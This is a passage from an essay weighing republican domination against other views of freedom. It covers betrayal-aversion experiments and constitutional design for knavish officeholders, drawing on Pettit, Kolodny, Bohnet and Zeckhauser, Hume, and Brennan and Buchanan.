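He considers several ways of drawing this line. Requiring an intention to constrain someone would be too narrow. If the wind blows a door shut and the janitor forgets to check it, the person inside is unfree to leave even though nobody meant to trap him.

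Defining unfreedom as any obstacle caused by a human action would include too much. Suppose a falling leaf bounces off a street lamp and lands under your foot, and you slip and break your ankle. You can't play tennis, but the people who built the lamp haven't made you unfree to play. This definition would also leave out some clear cases. If a rock traps a boy in a cave, and passers-by could release him by stepping on a button but don't bother, they make him unfree even though they didn't put the rock there.

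Moral responsibility handles these examples better. But people who disagree about what we owe one another would then also disagree about who is unfree.

Under Schmidt's own test, roughly, an obstacle makes you unfree if someone imposed it or failed to remove it, and had enough evidence to foresee that this would leave freedom worse distributed. He doesn't expect anyone to make unreasonable sacrifices to prevent this.

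By this test, a flood can make people unfree. If an engineer knows that closing a sluice gate would protect Tom's street but doesn't bother to close it, Tom is unfree to live in his flat. If the only way to save the flat was to move the whole town uphill, he is merely unable to live there. Most floods in towns depend partly on people's decisions about drains, dams and building land, so many will be hard to classify as simply natural. Rosa isn't unfree just because her landlord could evict her, since Schmidt rejects the republican view that unused power takes away freedom.

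His test awkwardly implies that if locking up a terrorist stops him from abducting many people, and so improves the distribution of freedom, the terrorist is unable, but not unfree, to leave his cell. Schmidt accepts this but adds that the man still has very little freedom. Readers who find this result absurd can reject his definition of unfreedom and still agree that a natural obstacle can restrict people as much as a human one.

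### Power or inferiority

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks people do have a complaint against other people that they can't have against rivers, but that republicans have misidentified it. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that everyone has a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls the republican concern with domination "an unstable amalgam" of a concern with hierarchy and a concern with protection from invasion. If Rosa only wants protection, she can ask how likely an eviction is, as Tom asks about the river. If she objects to having a superior, her complaint is about the relationship, and the mere possibility of harm isn't enough to support it.

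Kolodny doesn't object to every hierarchy. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, explains what Kolodny calls tempering factors, which make a hierarchy less objectionable. Flight attendants have authority over passengers only in a particular setting, and teachers can tell students to do only certain things. It also helps if people can easily leave. Rosa would have less to complain about if plenty of similar flats were nearby, even if her landlord could still evict her.

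He also takes up Simpson's version of the coalition problem, and accuses republicans of finding domination everywhere because they object to the mere possibility of interference by any agent, including a group. He thinks his own view avoids this problem because it holds that only another individual can be your superior.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit answers by distinguishing what an agent can do from what might happen. Rosa's landlord can evict her today. He actually has that power, even if he never uses it. Tom's landlord can't break Tom's lease now, but he might one day get the power to. Tom should worry about this only as much as it is probable. Rosa also has reason to worry about how probable an eviction is, but her landlord's power gives her a separate reason to worry, however unlikely he is to use it.

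The distinction answers the charge that republicans worry about things that aren't actual. But a river's capacity to flood is also actual, so the distinction alone doesn't explain why only a landlord's power should matter apart from how likely he is to use it. Pettit still needs the earlier arguments about persons and permission to explain that. Kolodny could also grant that the landlord's power is actual and ask what is wrong with it if it doesn't make Rosa his inferior.

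Pettit and Kolodny also disagree about words such as "mastery" and "servitude". Kolodny says these words refer to being beneath another person, not to being exposed to another's will. Pettit replies that a master is someone with power over others, and that his higher rank follows once everybody knows about that power. Both use slavery and caste as examples, but these involve too many wrongs to settle which complaint is basic. Pettit concludes that power and inferiority are separate grounds for complaint, each with its own attractions.

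The two views lead to different conclusions when nobody takes any notice of the power. As Pettit reads him, Kolodny thinks a person's greater power subordinates someone only if he uses it, he welcomes it, or the weaker person submits to it, for instance by feeling afraid or grateful. Domination requires only that the powerful person knows he can interfere. Suppose Rosa mistakenly believes that she has a secure lease, and her landlord knows she hasn't but takes no interest. On Pettit's view he dominates her, but on Kolodny's it seems he doesn't subordinate her. Icardi gives a similar example from Kramer, in which a gentle giant could do what he liked to a community but goes to live on a nearby hill because he doesn't want to interfere. Republicans generally say that the giant dominates the community, but Kolodny denies that the giant makes anyone his inferior.

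Pettit argues that this leaves Kolodny with too weak a case for changing the law. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the only problem, Pettit says, Torvald could solve it through goodwill, perhaps while regretting his power. Nora could also solve it by defying him, and she might be partly to blame if she didn't. Domination ends only when the law removes Torvald's power, and then it ends whether or not either of them notices. Pettit compares such laws to antibodies, which make someone immune just by being in her blood.

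This is somewhat unfair to Kolodny. Pettit himself reports that any one of the three conditions is enough for subordination, and that submission includes ordinary anxiety about what the stronger person might do. So Torvald's goodwill wouldn't end Nora's subordination if she was still worried, and she would have good reason to worry while he could ruin her. Pettit's objection works better for a wife who completely trusts a husband who wants no power over her. Kolodny would need a different complaint about such a marriage, perhaps that the law gives all wives a lower status than their husbands.

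Kolodny gives an example that poses a problem for republicans. Suppose the law punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people, but both punishments deter equally well. White people then have no more power than black people, but the law still treats black people as inferior. Neither the average nor the minimum would reveal this problem, because black and white people could have the same chance of avoiding an assault whatever an attacker's disposition.

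### Domination without a dominator

Pettit's definition rules out domination by a river, because interference must be something an agent does knowingly. But natural misfortune and social change can still put people in someone else's power. He mentions people born with a limited capacity to earn a living, and workers whose skills a new technology makes useless. Others may exploit their need and get them to sign contracts that leave them open to domination. A flood could similarly leave Tom so poor that he has to rent a room on whatever terms the owner offers. Pettit thinks the state should support people in this position. If it doesn't, they have a complaint against it, even if nobody is to blame for their misfortune.

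A group can dominate people if it is organised to act as one agent. A local council, for example, can make new plans as circumstances change. A team of lifeguards may have plans for only a few kinds of emergency, but it would still dominate swimmers if it had unlimited power to decide who could go into the water. Drivers also coordinate by following the rules of the road to avoid collisions, but Pettit says they have no collective power to attack cyclists because they have no shared plan to do so.

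Gädeke thinks that people can also be dominated by a system of norms, without any particular person dominating them. She describes a woman in a sexist society who avoids depending on any man, but still can't change the norms that limit her life. In another example, a cab driver passes a person of colour and picks up a white person further back in the queue. Icardi thinks Gädeke's account captures an injustice that Kolodny's misses, because the people who suffer it have no identifiable superior.

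Kolodny replies that it is hard to make sense of domination unless someone or something does the dominating. He doesn't think the driver interferes with anyone's choice by failing to stop. In his view, the example shows that white people have more power than people of colour to get what they want from others, which his account already counts as a form of hierarchy. He would call white people a dominant group, but he would not say that the group dominates people of colour.

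Neither norms nor rivers have a will, so if norms can dominate people, republicans need another explanation of why rivers can't. They could say that people sustain norms and could change them by behaving differently. That seems a good reason to hold people responsible for norms. But we still wouldn't know whose dispositions to take a minimum over, because the harm doesn't depend on whether any one person changes their mind.

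### Ten murders or twelve accidents

Suppose a city can afford only one of two programmes. One would prevent ten murders a year and the other twelve fatal accidents, with victims of similar age and health. Murderers behave differently from natural hazards, and they wrong their victims. Neither fact by itself shows that the city should choose the murder programme, though people might favour it for either reason.

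The behaviour of murderers affects how many lives the programme saves. If better street lighting moved four of the ten murders to darker streets, it would prevent only six. If it led to arrests that deterred three more killings, it would prevent thirteen. But if the city's estimate of ten already allows for such effects, there is no reason to count them again. Responding to a defence is also different from wronging someone. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without wronging anybody. A drunk driver can wrong the person he runs over without responding to any defence, so some of the twelve accidents may be wrongs too.

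If murder is worse than accidental death because it wrongs the victim, the city can give each murder more weight. But preventing the ten murders is better only if each counts for more than 1.2 accidental deaths. In a city of a million people who all face the same risks, the accident programme would lower each person's yearly chance of dying by twelve in a million, and the murder programme by ten in a million. A resident who only wanted to stay alive would therefore choose the accident programme.

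The city might have a special duty to prevent murders, perhaps because it forbids residents to carry weapons for protection. Establishing such a duty would need a separate argument about what governments owe people. The duty would be much clearer if the city's own police were committing the murders.

Republicans have less reason to prefer the murder programme than one might expect. If courts reliably convict murderers, then on Laborde's or Gädeke's account an ordinary killer does not dominate his victim, just as a mugger does not. Stopping the killer therefore saves the victim's life but does not end any domination.

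But suppose the ten victims would be women whose husbands know that the courts won't punish them. Ending the husbands' impunity would save those ten women and free thousands of other wives from their husbands' power, including wives whose husbands would never have hurt them. That freedom could be worth more than two additional lives, but the number of murders prevented doesn't measure it. Persuading the ten violent husbands to be kinder would save the same lives without giving the other wives any more protection.

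The city would face a similar choice about tenants if it could spend the same money either on secure leases for 100 people like Rosa or on a wall to protect 200 people like Tom. If each measure removed the whole 1% risk, the leases would save an average of one home a year and the wall would save two. Anyone who prefers the leases has to think that freeing 100 people from depending on their landlords' goodwill is worth at least one more lost home a year.

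## Whether people treat risk from agents differently: the experiments

Philosophers disagree about whether Rosa, whose landlord might evict her, is worse off than Tom, whose flat might flood. Economists have tested whether people behave as if a risk from another person is worse than a risk from chance. They offer volunteers a gamble for real money and let either a chance device or another person decide the result.

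### The lowest acceptable odds

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, offered students in the Boston area a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that would pay either $15 or $8. They compared three versions:

- **Solo lottery (25 people).** Chance decided the result, and nobody else received anything.
- **Shared lottery (29 pairs).** Chance decided the result, but it also affected a passive partner. The partner received $10 if the decider refused the gamble, $15 if the decider won and $22 if the decider lost.
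- **Trust game (31 pairs).** The payments were the same as in the shared lottery, but the partner chose between $15 each and $22 for herself with $8 for the decider.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each decider how high the probability of getting $15 would have to be before they would gamble. Deciders learned the actual probability only afterwards. It came from the trust game, where nine of the 31 partners chose to split the money equally, so the lotteries used 29%. If a decider's threshold was no higher than the actual probability, the gamble went ahead, and otherwise the decider got $10. This gives people no reason to exaggerate, because someone who would accept 30% but asks for 50% will miss a gamble she wanted if the actual probability is 40%.

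The gamble breaks even at a probability of 2/7, or about 29%. Most people wanted better odds than that, especially from a person:

| | Mean threshold | Median threshold | Average winnings at the mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo lottery | 0.37 | 0.30 | $10.59 |
| Shared lottery | 0.32 | 0.29 | $10.24 |
| Trust game | 0.54 | 0.50 | $11.78 |

The two lotteries didn't differ significantly, so concern about the partner's winnings probably doesn't explain the result. The gap between the trust game and the shared lottery was significant, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser interpret it as a betrayal cost, a loss people suffer beyond the missing money when someone lets them down.

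We can estimate its size by treating the averages as one person's answers. Let $15 be worth 1 to her, $8 from a lottery 0, and $8 from a partner who betrays her −b. Her threshold in the shared lottery then equals the value of the certain $10, which is 0.32. In the trust game, her threshold of 0.54 has to satisfy:

0.32 = 0.54 × 1 − 0.46 × b, so b = 0.22/0.46, or about 0.48

The distance from 0 to 1 represents $7, so if value is proportional to money, being betrayed is as bad for her as losing about $3.35. Getting $8 from a partner who betrays her is then worth about as much to her as getting $4.65 from a lottery.

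Bohnet and Zeckhauser accept that their data fit other explanations too. People may dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger's character, or owing money to someone's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser prefer their own explanation because in other experiments employers would pay to punish workers who took a high wage and then shirked. Those experiments show that betrayal makes people angry, but not that people set their thresholds to avoid the anger.

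Even if the betrayal explanation is right, these people weren't using the minimum measure. A partner might take the $22 and leave the decider with $8, so someone who went by the minimum would trust only if every partner was honest. That is a threshold of 1, and the mean threshold rose only to 0.54. Betrayal adds an extra loss to the average, like the insult we added to Rosa's eviction, and that loss matters less as betrayal becomes less likely.

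### Six countries

In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) added five countries to the American results, for a total of 833 students. They scaled the payments to the local wage of a student research assistant.

| | Trust game | Shared lottery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Turkey | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
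| China | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| **All** | **0.55** | **0.40** | **0.15** |

The difference has the same sign in every country and is highly significant over the whole sample, but the evidence for individual countries is weaker. Bohnet and colleagues count four countries as significant, but the Swiss difference is significant only at the 10% level in their main test, though it reaches the 5% level in a regression that adjusts for age, sex and wealth. The American figures are the ones from 2004, so they aren't a new test. The differences in China and Brazil could be due to chance, but with only 21 to 49 deciders per game there, a real effect would be easy to miss.

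### When people know the odds

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found almost the opposite. They told people the odds and asked for a yes-or-no answer.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning first asked 77 students at Cornell University what they would do if a stranger handed over $5 and the experimenters raised it to $20. The students could keep it all or give $10 back, and 62% said they would give $10 back. The researchers then sorted nearly all of the students into two groups, one in which 80% were trustworthy and another in which 46% were, so they could tell each new participant the true odds of meeting a trustworthy partner. The new participants also decided whether to bet $5 on an urn with the same odds of winning $10.

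| Chance of getting $10 | Bet on the urn | Trusted the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 28.6% | 54.3% |
| 80% | 77.5% | 70.0% |

At 46%, handing over $5 returns only $4.60 on average. Most people refused to bet on an urn at those odds but accepted the same odds from a person. At 80%, the difference between urn and partner was small and not significant. The percentages are rough because there were only 75 participants, but the odds had a significantly smaller effect on trusting than on betting.

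Fetchenhauer and Dunning think the results conflict with the earlier ones because the question was put differently. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's deciders named the terms on which they would deal with an unspecified stranger. The Cornell students already had a particular partner, and refusing would have signalled distrust of that person. In another experiment that Fetchenhauer and Dunning describe, over 60% of people handed over the money when they already had a partner, but only about 35% did when they would get a partner only by handing it over.

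The Cornell students may also have been generous, since their partner got nothing if they kept the $5, whereas Bohnet and Zeckhauser's partners still got $10. In a further experiment, 57% of people trusted a partner and 25% bet on a coin toss. Only 28% bet on a coin toss that paid another person what the partner would have received, which counts against generosity as the explanation.

In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue that a social norm drives much of this trust. If so, people may depend on a stranger out of politeness even though they dislike it. Rosa might put off asking a friendly landlord for a lease because the request would suggest that she doesn't trust him. We could infer little from her silence about how she feels about his power.

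### Discomfort with unknown odds

In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, deciders named a threshold without knowing the actual probability. Bohnet and colleagues argued in 2008 that this couldn't affect the answers. A threshold determines what you would do at each possible probability, so your guess about which one is true shouldn't matter.

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, reply that this holds only for people who consider each possible probability separately. Many people instead look at their overall chance of each prize, so their guesses do matter.

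An invented example shows how. Someone dislikes unknown odds so much that she squares any chance she is unsure of, treating 50% as 25%. She is certain of at least $8, so she values an answer at:

8 + 2 × (chance of at least $10)² + 5 × (chance of $15)²

Suppose she thinks the share of honest partners is either 40% or 80%, with equal probability. If she is willing to gamble at 40%, she has a 0.6 chance of $15 and a 0.4 chance of $8, which she values at $10.52. If she holds out for 80%, she has a 0.4 chance of $15, a 0.5 chance of $10 and a 0.1 chance of $8, which she values at $10.42. She therefore accepts 40%. Now suppose she thinks the share is either 0 or 40%, again with equal probability. Accepting 40% gives her a 0.2 chance of $15, a 0.5 chance of $10 and a 0.3 chance of $8, which she values at $9.18, so she prefers a higher threshold and a certain $10. Her threshold rises because she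 is more pessimistic about people, even though her tastes are the same and she has no extra dislike of being betrayed.

So people may set a higher threshold in the trust game because they expect worse odds from strangers than from lotteries and also dislike unknown odds. This fits quite well with a result in *Conditional Cooperation and Betrayal Aversion* (2015), a study of people who contribute to a common pot if others do. The paper reports betrayal aversion among those who expected others to contribute little, but no evidence of it among those who expected others to contribute a lot.

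Li and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 248 students in Rotterdam. Some students bet on the letter on a hidden card, some on which of three snacks a partner would choose, and some on which of three ways of dividing money a partner would choose in a trust game. For each bet, the researchers found what known chance of winning €15 the student considered equally good. If a student considered a bet on an event and a bet against it each as good as a 45% chance, the two would add up to 90%. A total below 100% indicates a dislike of unknown odds.

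On an index of attitudes to unknown odds, where 0 is neutral and positive numbers mean dislike, the students averaged 0.07 for cards, 0.01 for snacks and −0.05 for the trust game. Only the figure for cards differed significantly from 0. The students disliked unknown odds less when the odds depended on people, whether or not the partner could betray anyone. They were also worse at telling likely from unlikely choices in the trust game, so they tended to prefer betting on a person when winning was unlikely and on a card when it was likely.

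Li and colleagues report no betrayal aversion, but their bets may not have been able to reveal it. A student could win €15 by correctly betting that the partner would be selfish, so the student sometimes gained from a selfish choice. The index combines bets on every choice the partner could make, so it measures how people feel about uncertain odds, not how much they mind losing money to someone who lets them down. The experiment is good evidence that people don't have a special dislike of uncertainty about other people, but weaker evidence about how much they mind being betrayed.

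### Later tests

The largest direct test also went against Bohnet and Zeckhauser. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies with 841 participants. The researchers varied the payments and made sure participants thought winning was equally likely, on average, in the trust game and the lottery. Neither study showed any betrayal aversion, and participants risked their money more readily on a person than on the lottery.

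In *Group identity and betrayal* (2022), Maria Polipciuc reports two very similar experiments that gave different results. She ran one shortly after her participants had joined randomly formed social groups, and the other seven months later. In the earlier experiment, betrayal aversion was positive, and equally strong towards members of the participant's own group and of other groups. In the later one, it was not significantly different from zero.

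In *What you don't know won't hurt you* (2012), Jason Aimone and Daniel Houser kept the probability of betrayal the same and varied whether people could find out that a partner had betrayed them. People were substantially less willing to trust when they might find out. Because the probability was the same and the partners were people in both cases, neither low expectations nor a general distaste for gambling on people explains the difference.

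This is probably the best evidence that betrayal hurts beyond the lost money, but it gives little support to the republican view. A partner has the same power over your money whether or not you learn what she did with it. Someone who objected to that power would object equally in both cases, but these people seem to have dreaded finding out. Whether an experiment finds betrayal aversion at all seems to depend on how the researchers ask the question.

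### The same damage from people and from nature

Other researchers study how bad people think damage is after it has happened. Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin ran four experiments on this in *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (2014). Volunteers judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively if people had caused it than if nature had. Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute the difference to the feelings a hazard arouses, and consider the decisions that result from it biased.

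Whether it is a bias depends on what the volunteers were judging. The loss of birds is the same whatever caused the spill, but a spill that people caused may also involve negligence, and negligent people may cause another one. Volunteers could reasonably take that into account if they were judging the whole event, but not if they were judging only the loss of birds.

Intention seems to matter too. Bohnet and colleagues cite a survey by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) in which people felt worse about intentional betrayals than about accidental failures with the same consequences, and wanted the betrayals punished more heavily. Bohnet and Zeckhauser suggest that the law reflects a similar attitude. A contract can exclude liability for accidental harm but not intentional harm.

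These findings support giving some harms extra weight, which an average can do. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that political leaders would rather run a 1% risk of dying in an accident than a 0.8% risk of being killed by a subordinate. A killing would then count for at least 1.25 accidental deaths, just enough to justify a city preventing ten murders instead of twelve fatal accidents. But this is an extrapolation from students who had a few dollars at stake, and nobody tested it on political leaders.

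### How to detect a preference for independence

A better test would tell people the odds and ask how much they would pay to have a chance device with the same odds replace their partner. If they only want to avoid the cost of betrayal, they should pay less as betrayal becomes less likely. With the cost of $3.35 estimated above, they would pay:

- $1.67 if half of all partners are honest
- 33 cents if 90% are
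- 3 cents if 99% are

Someone who valued independence for its own sake would pay about the same amount in all three cases, and would still pay it if she could never learn what her partner had done. Pessimism about people can't produce this pattern if participants believe the odds they are told. Researchers could check whether they do by measuring beliefs separately, as *Trust as a decision under ambiguity* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2018) did. Discomfort with unknown odds can't produce the pattern either, because the odds are known. People with that discomfort would pay to avoid any urn with an unknown mix of balls, whether or not another person was involved.

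The existing results give little sign of such a preference. With known odds of 80%, the Cornell students trusted a partner about as often as they bet on an urn, and at 46% they preferred the partner. However, a trust game removes most of what republicans object to. The partner's power lasts a few minutes and covers a few dollars, and the decider can avoid it by keeping her money. She also never has to decide whether to flatter the partner, because the partner is anonymous. Rosa's landlord has power over her home for as long as she lives there, and she sees him on the stairs. An experiment closer to her situation would have participants deal with the same partner for weeks, with something to lose if they annoyed him, and then offer to sell them a guarantee.

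Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the preference was justified. If people paid a fixed sum to escape a partner who was 99% reliable, a defender of averaging could call this an expensive habit learned from dealing with less reliable people. If they paid nothing, a republican could answer that a well-treated slave might also pay nothing to leave his master and still not be free.

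## Designing institutions for the worst officeholder

Citizens can't opt out of having rulers the way a volunteer in a trust game can keep her money if she distrusts her partner. They also know very little about the people who will hold office in thirty years. Whoever drafts a constitution has to decide what sort of officeholders to design it for.

### Hume's knave

David Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) endorses a maxim, which he credited to earlier political writers, that when a government is designed, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who cares only for his private interest. The constitution should then make it worth his while to serve the public. Without such checks, Hume thought, people have only their rulers' goodwill to protect their liberties and possessions, which amounts to "no security at all."

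Hume's maxim is close to taking a minimum over rulers' dispositions. A good king adds nothing to the score, just as a benevolent landlord adds nothing to the minimum for a tenant without a lease. But a knave isn't the worst possible ruler. He is greedy and ambitious, so a salary can tempt him and the threat of prison can frighten him. The maxim leaves out the zealot who would gladly die for his cause, and a constitution that relied only on rewards and punishments would do little to stop him.

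Hume found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact". One of his explanations is that people behave worse in groups. A man who would be ashamed to cheat for himself will cheat for his party, because his own side will approve and he soon learns to ignore his opponents. Hume's other explanation is that a senate decides by majority vote, so if self-interest sways most of its members, the whole senate acts as if none of them were honest.

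Voting can also make a senate behave better than its average member. Suppose a senate has 101 members, and each is a knave with probability 0.4, independently of the others. Knaves then have a majority only about 2% of the time, compared with about 98% if the probability is 0.6. Hume assumed that self-interest always sways the majority.

His main example also relies on some honesty. The House of Commons controlled the government's money and could have used it to take power from the king and the lords. Hume says it held back because the Crown had so many well-paid offices to give to members of the House. But he adds that the Crown needed the help of the "honest and disinterested part of the house" to win votes this way.

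### Harm that grows faster than abuse

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that it makes sense to plan for bad rulers even if many are decent, because a ruler who is worse than average does more harm than a ruler who is better than average prevents. They made this argument in *Predictive Power and the Choice among Regimes* (1983) and again in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* (1985), a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules*.

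Suppose we measure a ruler's abuse of power from 0 to 10, and the harm he does is the square of that number. (The figures are invented.) Half of rulers are at 0 and half are at 10. The average harm is:

0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 10² = 50

The average level of abuse is 5, but a ruler at that level would do only 25 units of harm. To do the average harm of 50 units, a ruler would have to be at about 7.1, the square root of 50.

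| Ruler the designers plan for | Abuse | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler with average abuse | 5 | 25 |
| Ruler who does average harm | 7.1 | 50 |
| Worst ruler | 10 | 100 |

So designers who must plan for a single typical ruler should choose one who is worse than average. This is still a way to plan for average harm, correctly calculated. Suppose a court could prevent all abuse at a cost of 40 units. Designers who planned for the ruler at 5 would wrongly reject it, while those who planned for the ruler at 7.1 or 10 would accept it. If the court cost 60, only designers who planned for the worst ruler would still want it, and they would spend 60 to prevent an average harm of 50.

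The difference is larger when bad rulers are rare. If one ruler in a hundred has an abuse level of 10 and the rest have a level of 0, the average level is 0.1 and the average harm is 1, the same harm a ruler at level 1 would do. That level is ten times the average but only a tenth of the worst.

Brennan and Buchanan use monopoly as an example. Suppose bread costs £2 a loaf to supply, and a town buys 10,000 loaves a week minus 1,000 for every £1 of the price. Half of all monopolists charge £2 out of public spirit, and half charge £6, which maximises their profit. At £6, the town buys 4,000 fewer loaves than at £2. Customers valued those loaves at between £0 and £4 more than they cost to supply, spread evenly across that range, so the loss is ½ × 4,000 × £4, or £8,000 a week. The average loss across all monopolists is therefore £4,000 a week. An economist who used the average price of £4 would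 get only ½ × 2,000 × £2, or £2,000.

This caution differs from the insurance that Brennan and Hamlin described, in which people give up some expected liberty to avoid a bad outcome. Brennan and Buchanan assume that citizens don't mind risk. They call this caution "quasi-risk aversion" because such citizens only look risk-averse.

The argument works only if harm grows faster than abuse. If half of ministers steal nothing and half steal £10 million, the average theft is £5 million, and planning for a minister who steals that much gives the right answer. For some abuses, harm may even grow more slowly. Once a ruler has closed nine of a country's ten newspapers, closing the last may not do ten times as much damage as closing the first. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice* argues that all existing defences of designing for self-interested people fail, including this one.

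Another of those defences compares a constitution to a contract. You check a builder's reputation and don't hire him if he seems likely to cheat, but your lawyer still drafts the contract as if he were a rogue, because that is the case in which you will need it. Brennan and Buchanan accept that whether to pay for a contract at all depends on what it costs, and that constitutional checks matter less if people are naturally considerate of others. The lawyer can decide what the contract should cover by imagining the worst builder, but you can't judge what it is worth without some idea of how common such builders are.

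They also expect politics to attract bad rulers. If a government auctions a monopoly, the highest bidder will probably be someone who intends to exploit it fully. Similarly, people who want power over others will try hardest to get into office. Suppose 10% of the population want power for selfish reasons and are five times as likely as other people to stand for election. They would make up about 36% of the candidates (0.5/1.4). This is a good reason not to assume that politicians are like the general population, but it changes only the probabilities used to calculate the average.

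### Restraints that change dispositions

So far we have assumed that rulers have the same dispositions under any constitution. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, the economist Bruno Frey (1997) objects that distrustful laws can destroy people's goodwill towards the state. He thinks a constitution should be strict enough to deter exploitation but also convey trust in citizens and politicians. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) make the same objection directly to the argument that harm grows disproportionately.

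Suppose one ruler in ten is at 10 on the scale of abuse and the rest are at 0, so the average harm is 10. A strict constitution prevents anyone from going above 6. If nobody's disposition changes, the average harm falls to 0.1 × 36 = 3.6. But suppose a share m of the good rulers resent the restrictions and start abusing their power as far as the constitution allows. The average harm is then:

3.6 + 0.9 × m × 36 = 3.6 + 32.4m

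This is more than 10 if m is above about 20%. If half of rulers were bad to begin with, resentment could not make the strict constitution worse. Even if every ruler went to 6, the average harm would be 36 instead of 50. Frey's objection therefore matters most where people are already fairly honest.

The worst case improves either way, with harm falling from 100 to 36. Someone who judges only by the worst case will always favour the strict constitution, even if it turns every good ruler into a bad one.

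Lost goodwill can also lower the minimum if the restraints depend on other people's honesty, as Simpson's argument about civic virtue suggests they must. Suppose a dishonest minister can steal only when the auditor fails to do her job. If she does it 90% of the time, the public has a 0.90 chance of keeping its money even with the worst minister. If the rules treat her as a suspect too, and she becomes careless and does her job only 60% of the time, the minimum falls to 0.60.

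Brennan and Buchanan expect strict rules to encourage goodwill. In one of their games, a player gains $1 by cheating a partner who cooperates, but loses $20 by cooperating with a partner who cheats. A mildly altruistic player, who values each dollar her partner receives at ten cents, will cooperate only if she expects about 90% of partners to do the same. A few cheats can therefore lead everyone to cheat, and rules that restrain those few make it safe for others to be generous.

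*In defense of knavish constitutions* adds that politics turns people into knaves under any constitution, and that constitutions with strict constraints cultivate virtue better than those without. If so, the good rulers in the example wouldn't stay at 0 under a trusting constitution, and the strict one wouldn't be to blame for all the abuse that followed.

### Experiments on control

The best-known laboratory test is *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld. One player, the agent, started with 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave him free or force him to give at least a small amount, which was 5, 10 or 20 in different versions. Agents decided what they would do in each case. Their average gifts were roughly:

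| Lowest gift the principal could require | Agent left free | Agent controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17 | 25 |

In the version with a required gift of 10, control improved the worst case, raising the principal's minimum from 0 to 20 points, but lowered the average from about 46 to 35. With a required gift of 20, control was better by both measures. Most of the agents who gave less when controlled said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

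Later results were weaker. In *Hidden costs of control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner ran the versions with required gifts of 5 and 10 four more times, with 476 participants in all. Control again made many agents less generous, but the loss was usually too small to significantly reduce the benefit of forcing selfish agents to give something.

Bohnet, Frey and Huck predicted that people would keep a contract if enforcement was weak or strong, but not if it was moderate, and their laboratory results supported this. Weak enforcement made people more trustworthy, and moderate enforcement made them less trustworthy. One possible reason is that when the law does little, people deal only with partners they trust, so a good reputation is valuable. Moderate enforcement may make people willing to deal with strangers but be too weak to stop those strangers from cheating.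 A country that replaces trust with moderately enforced rules could therefore do worse than one that keeps either trust or strict rules.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. When six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, about twice as many came late, and they went on doing so after the centres dropped the fine. This suggests that repealing a bad rule may not restore the goodwill it destroyed. In a survey of 4,799 people in Germany for *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2021), many supported vaccination and a contact-tracing app less if the state made them compulsory. Few reacted this way to masks, and people who trusted the government were less likely to object. Frey co-wrote a review of the wider research, which reports convincing evidence that outside incentives sometimes strengthen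 people's own motivation and sometimes weaken it.

None of these studies tested constitutions, and there are reasons to expect officeholders to react differently. Falk and Kosfeld's agents knew that a particular person had chosen to restrict them. When the experimenters imposed the required gift of 10 themselves, agents gave considerably more than those whose principal had imposed it. A constitutional rule is more like the experimenters' requirement, because it applies to everyone who will ever hold the office and doesn't imply distrust of any particular person. The experiments also measured generosity, whereas constitutional checks are mainly meant to prevent theft and oppression. A judge who refuses to work unpaid overtime because she resents an audit does the public some harm, but much less than a judge who takes bribes.

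### Precautions that create other dangers

A restraint can also backfire without changing anyone's character. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's chapter *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014), shows how often Americans have defended constitutional rules as precautions against the worst case. In the debates over ratifying the US Constitution, a pamphleteer writing as Brutus proposed that the people should never let their rulers do anything that could injure them. Taken literally, this rule would leave a government with almost no powers, much as Harsanyi's job-seeker would never board a plane. Henry Lee, who supported the Constitution, complained that its opponents objected to possible dangers without considering how probable they were. James Wilson, another supporter, said that its framers had to guard against possible dangers as well as probable ones.

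Vermeule distinguishes two defenses of Hume's maxim. If designers can estimate how many officeholders will be knaves, they can give extra weight to the disproportionate harm knaves do, as Brennan and Buchanan argue. If they have no sound basis for an estimate, they may plan as if every officeholder will be a knave, which Vermeule calls a kind of "maximin constitutionalism".

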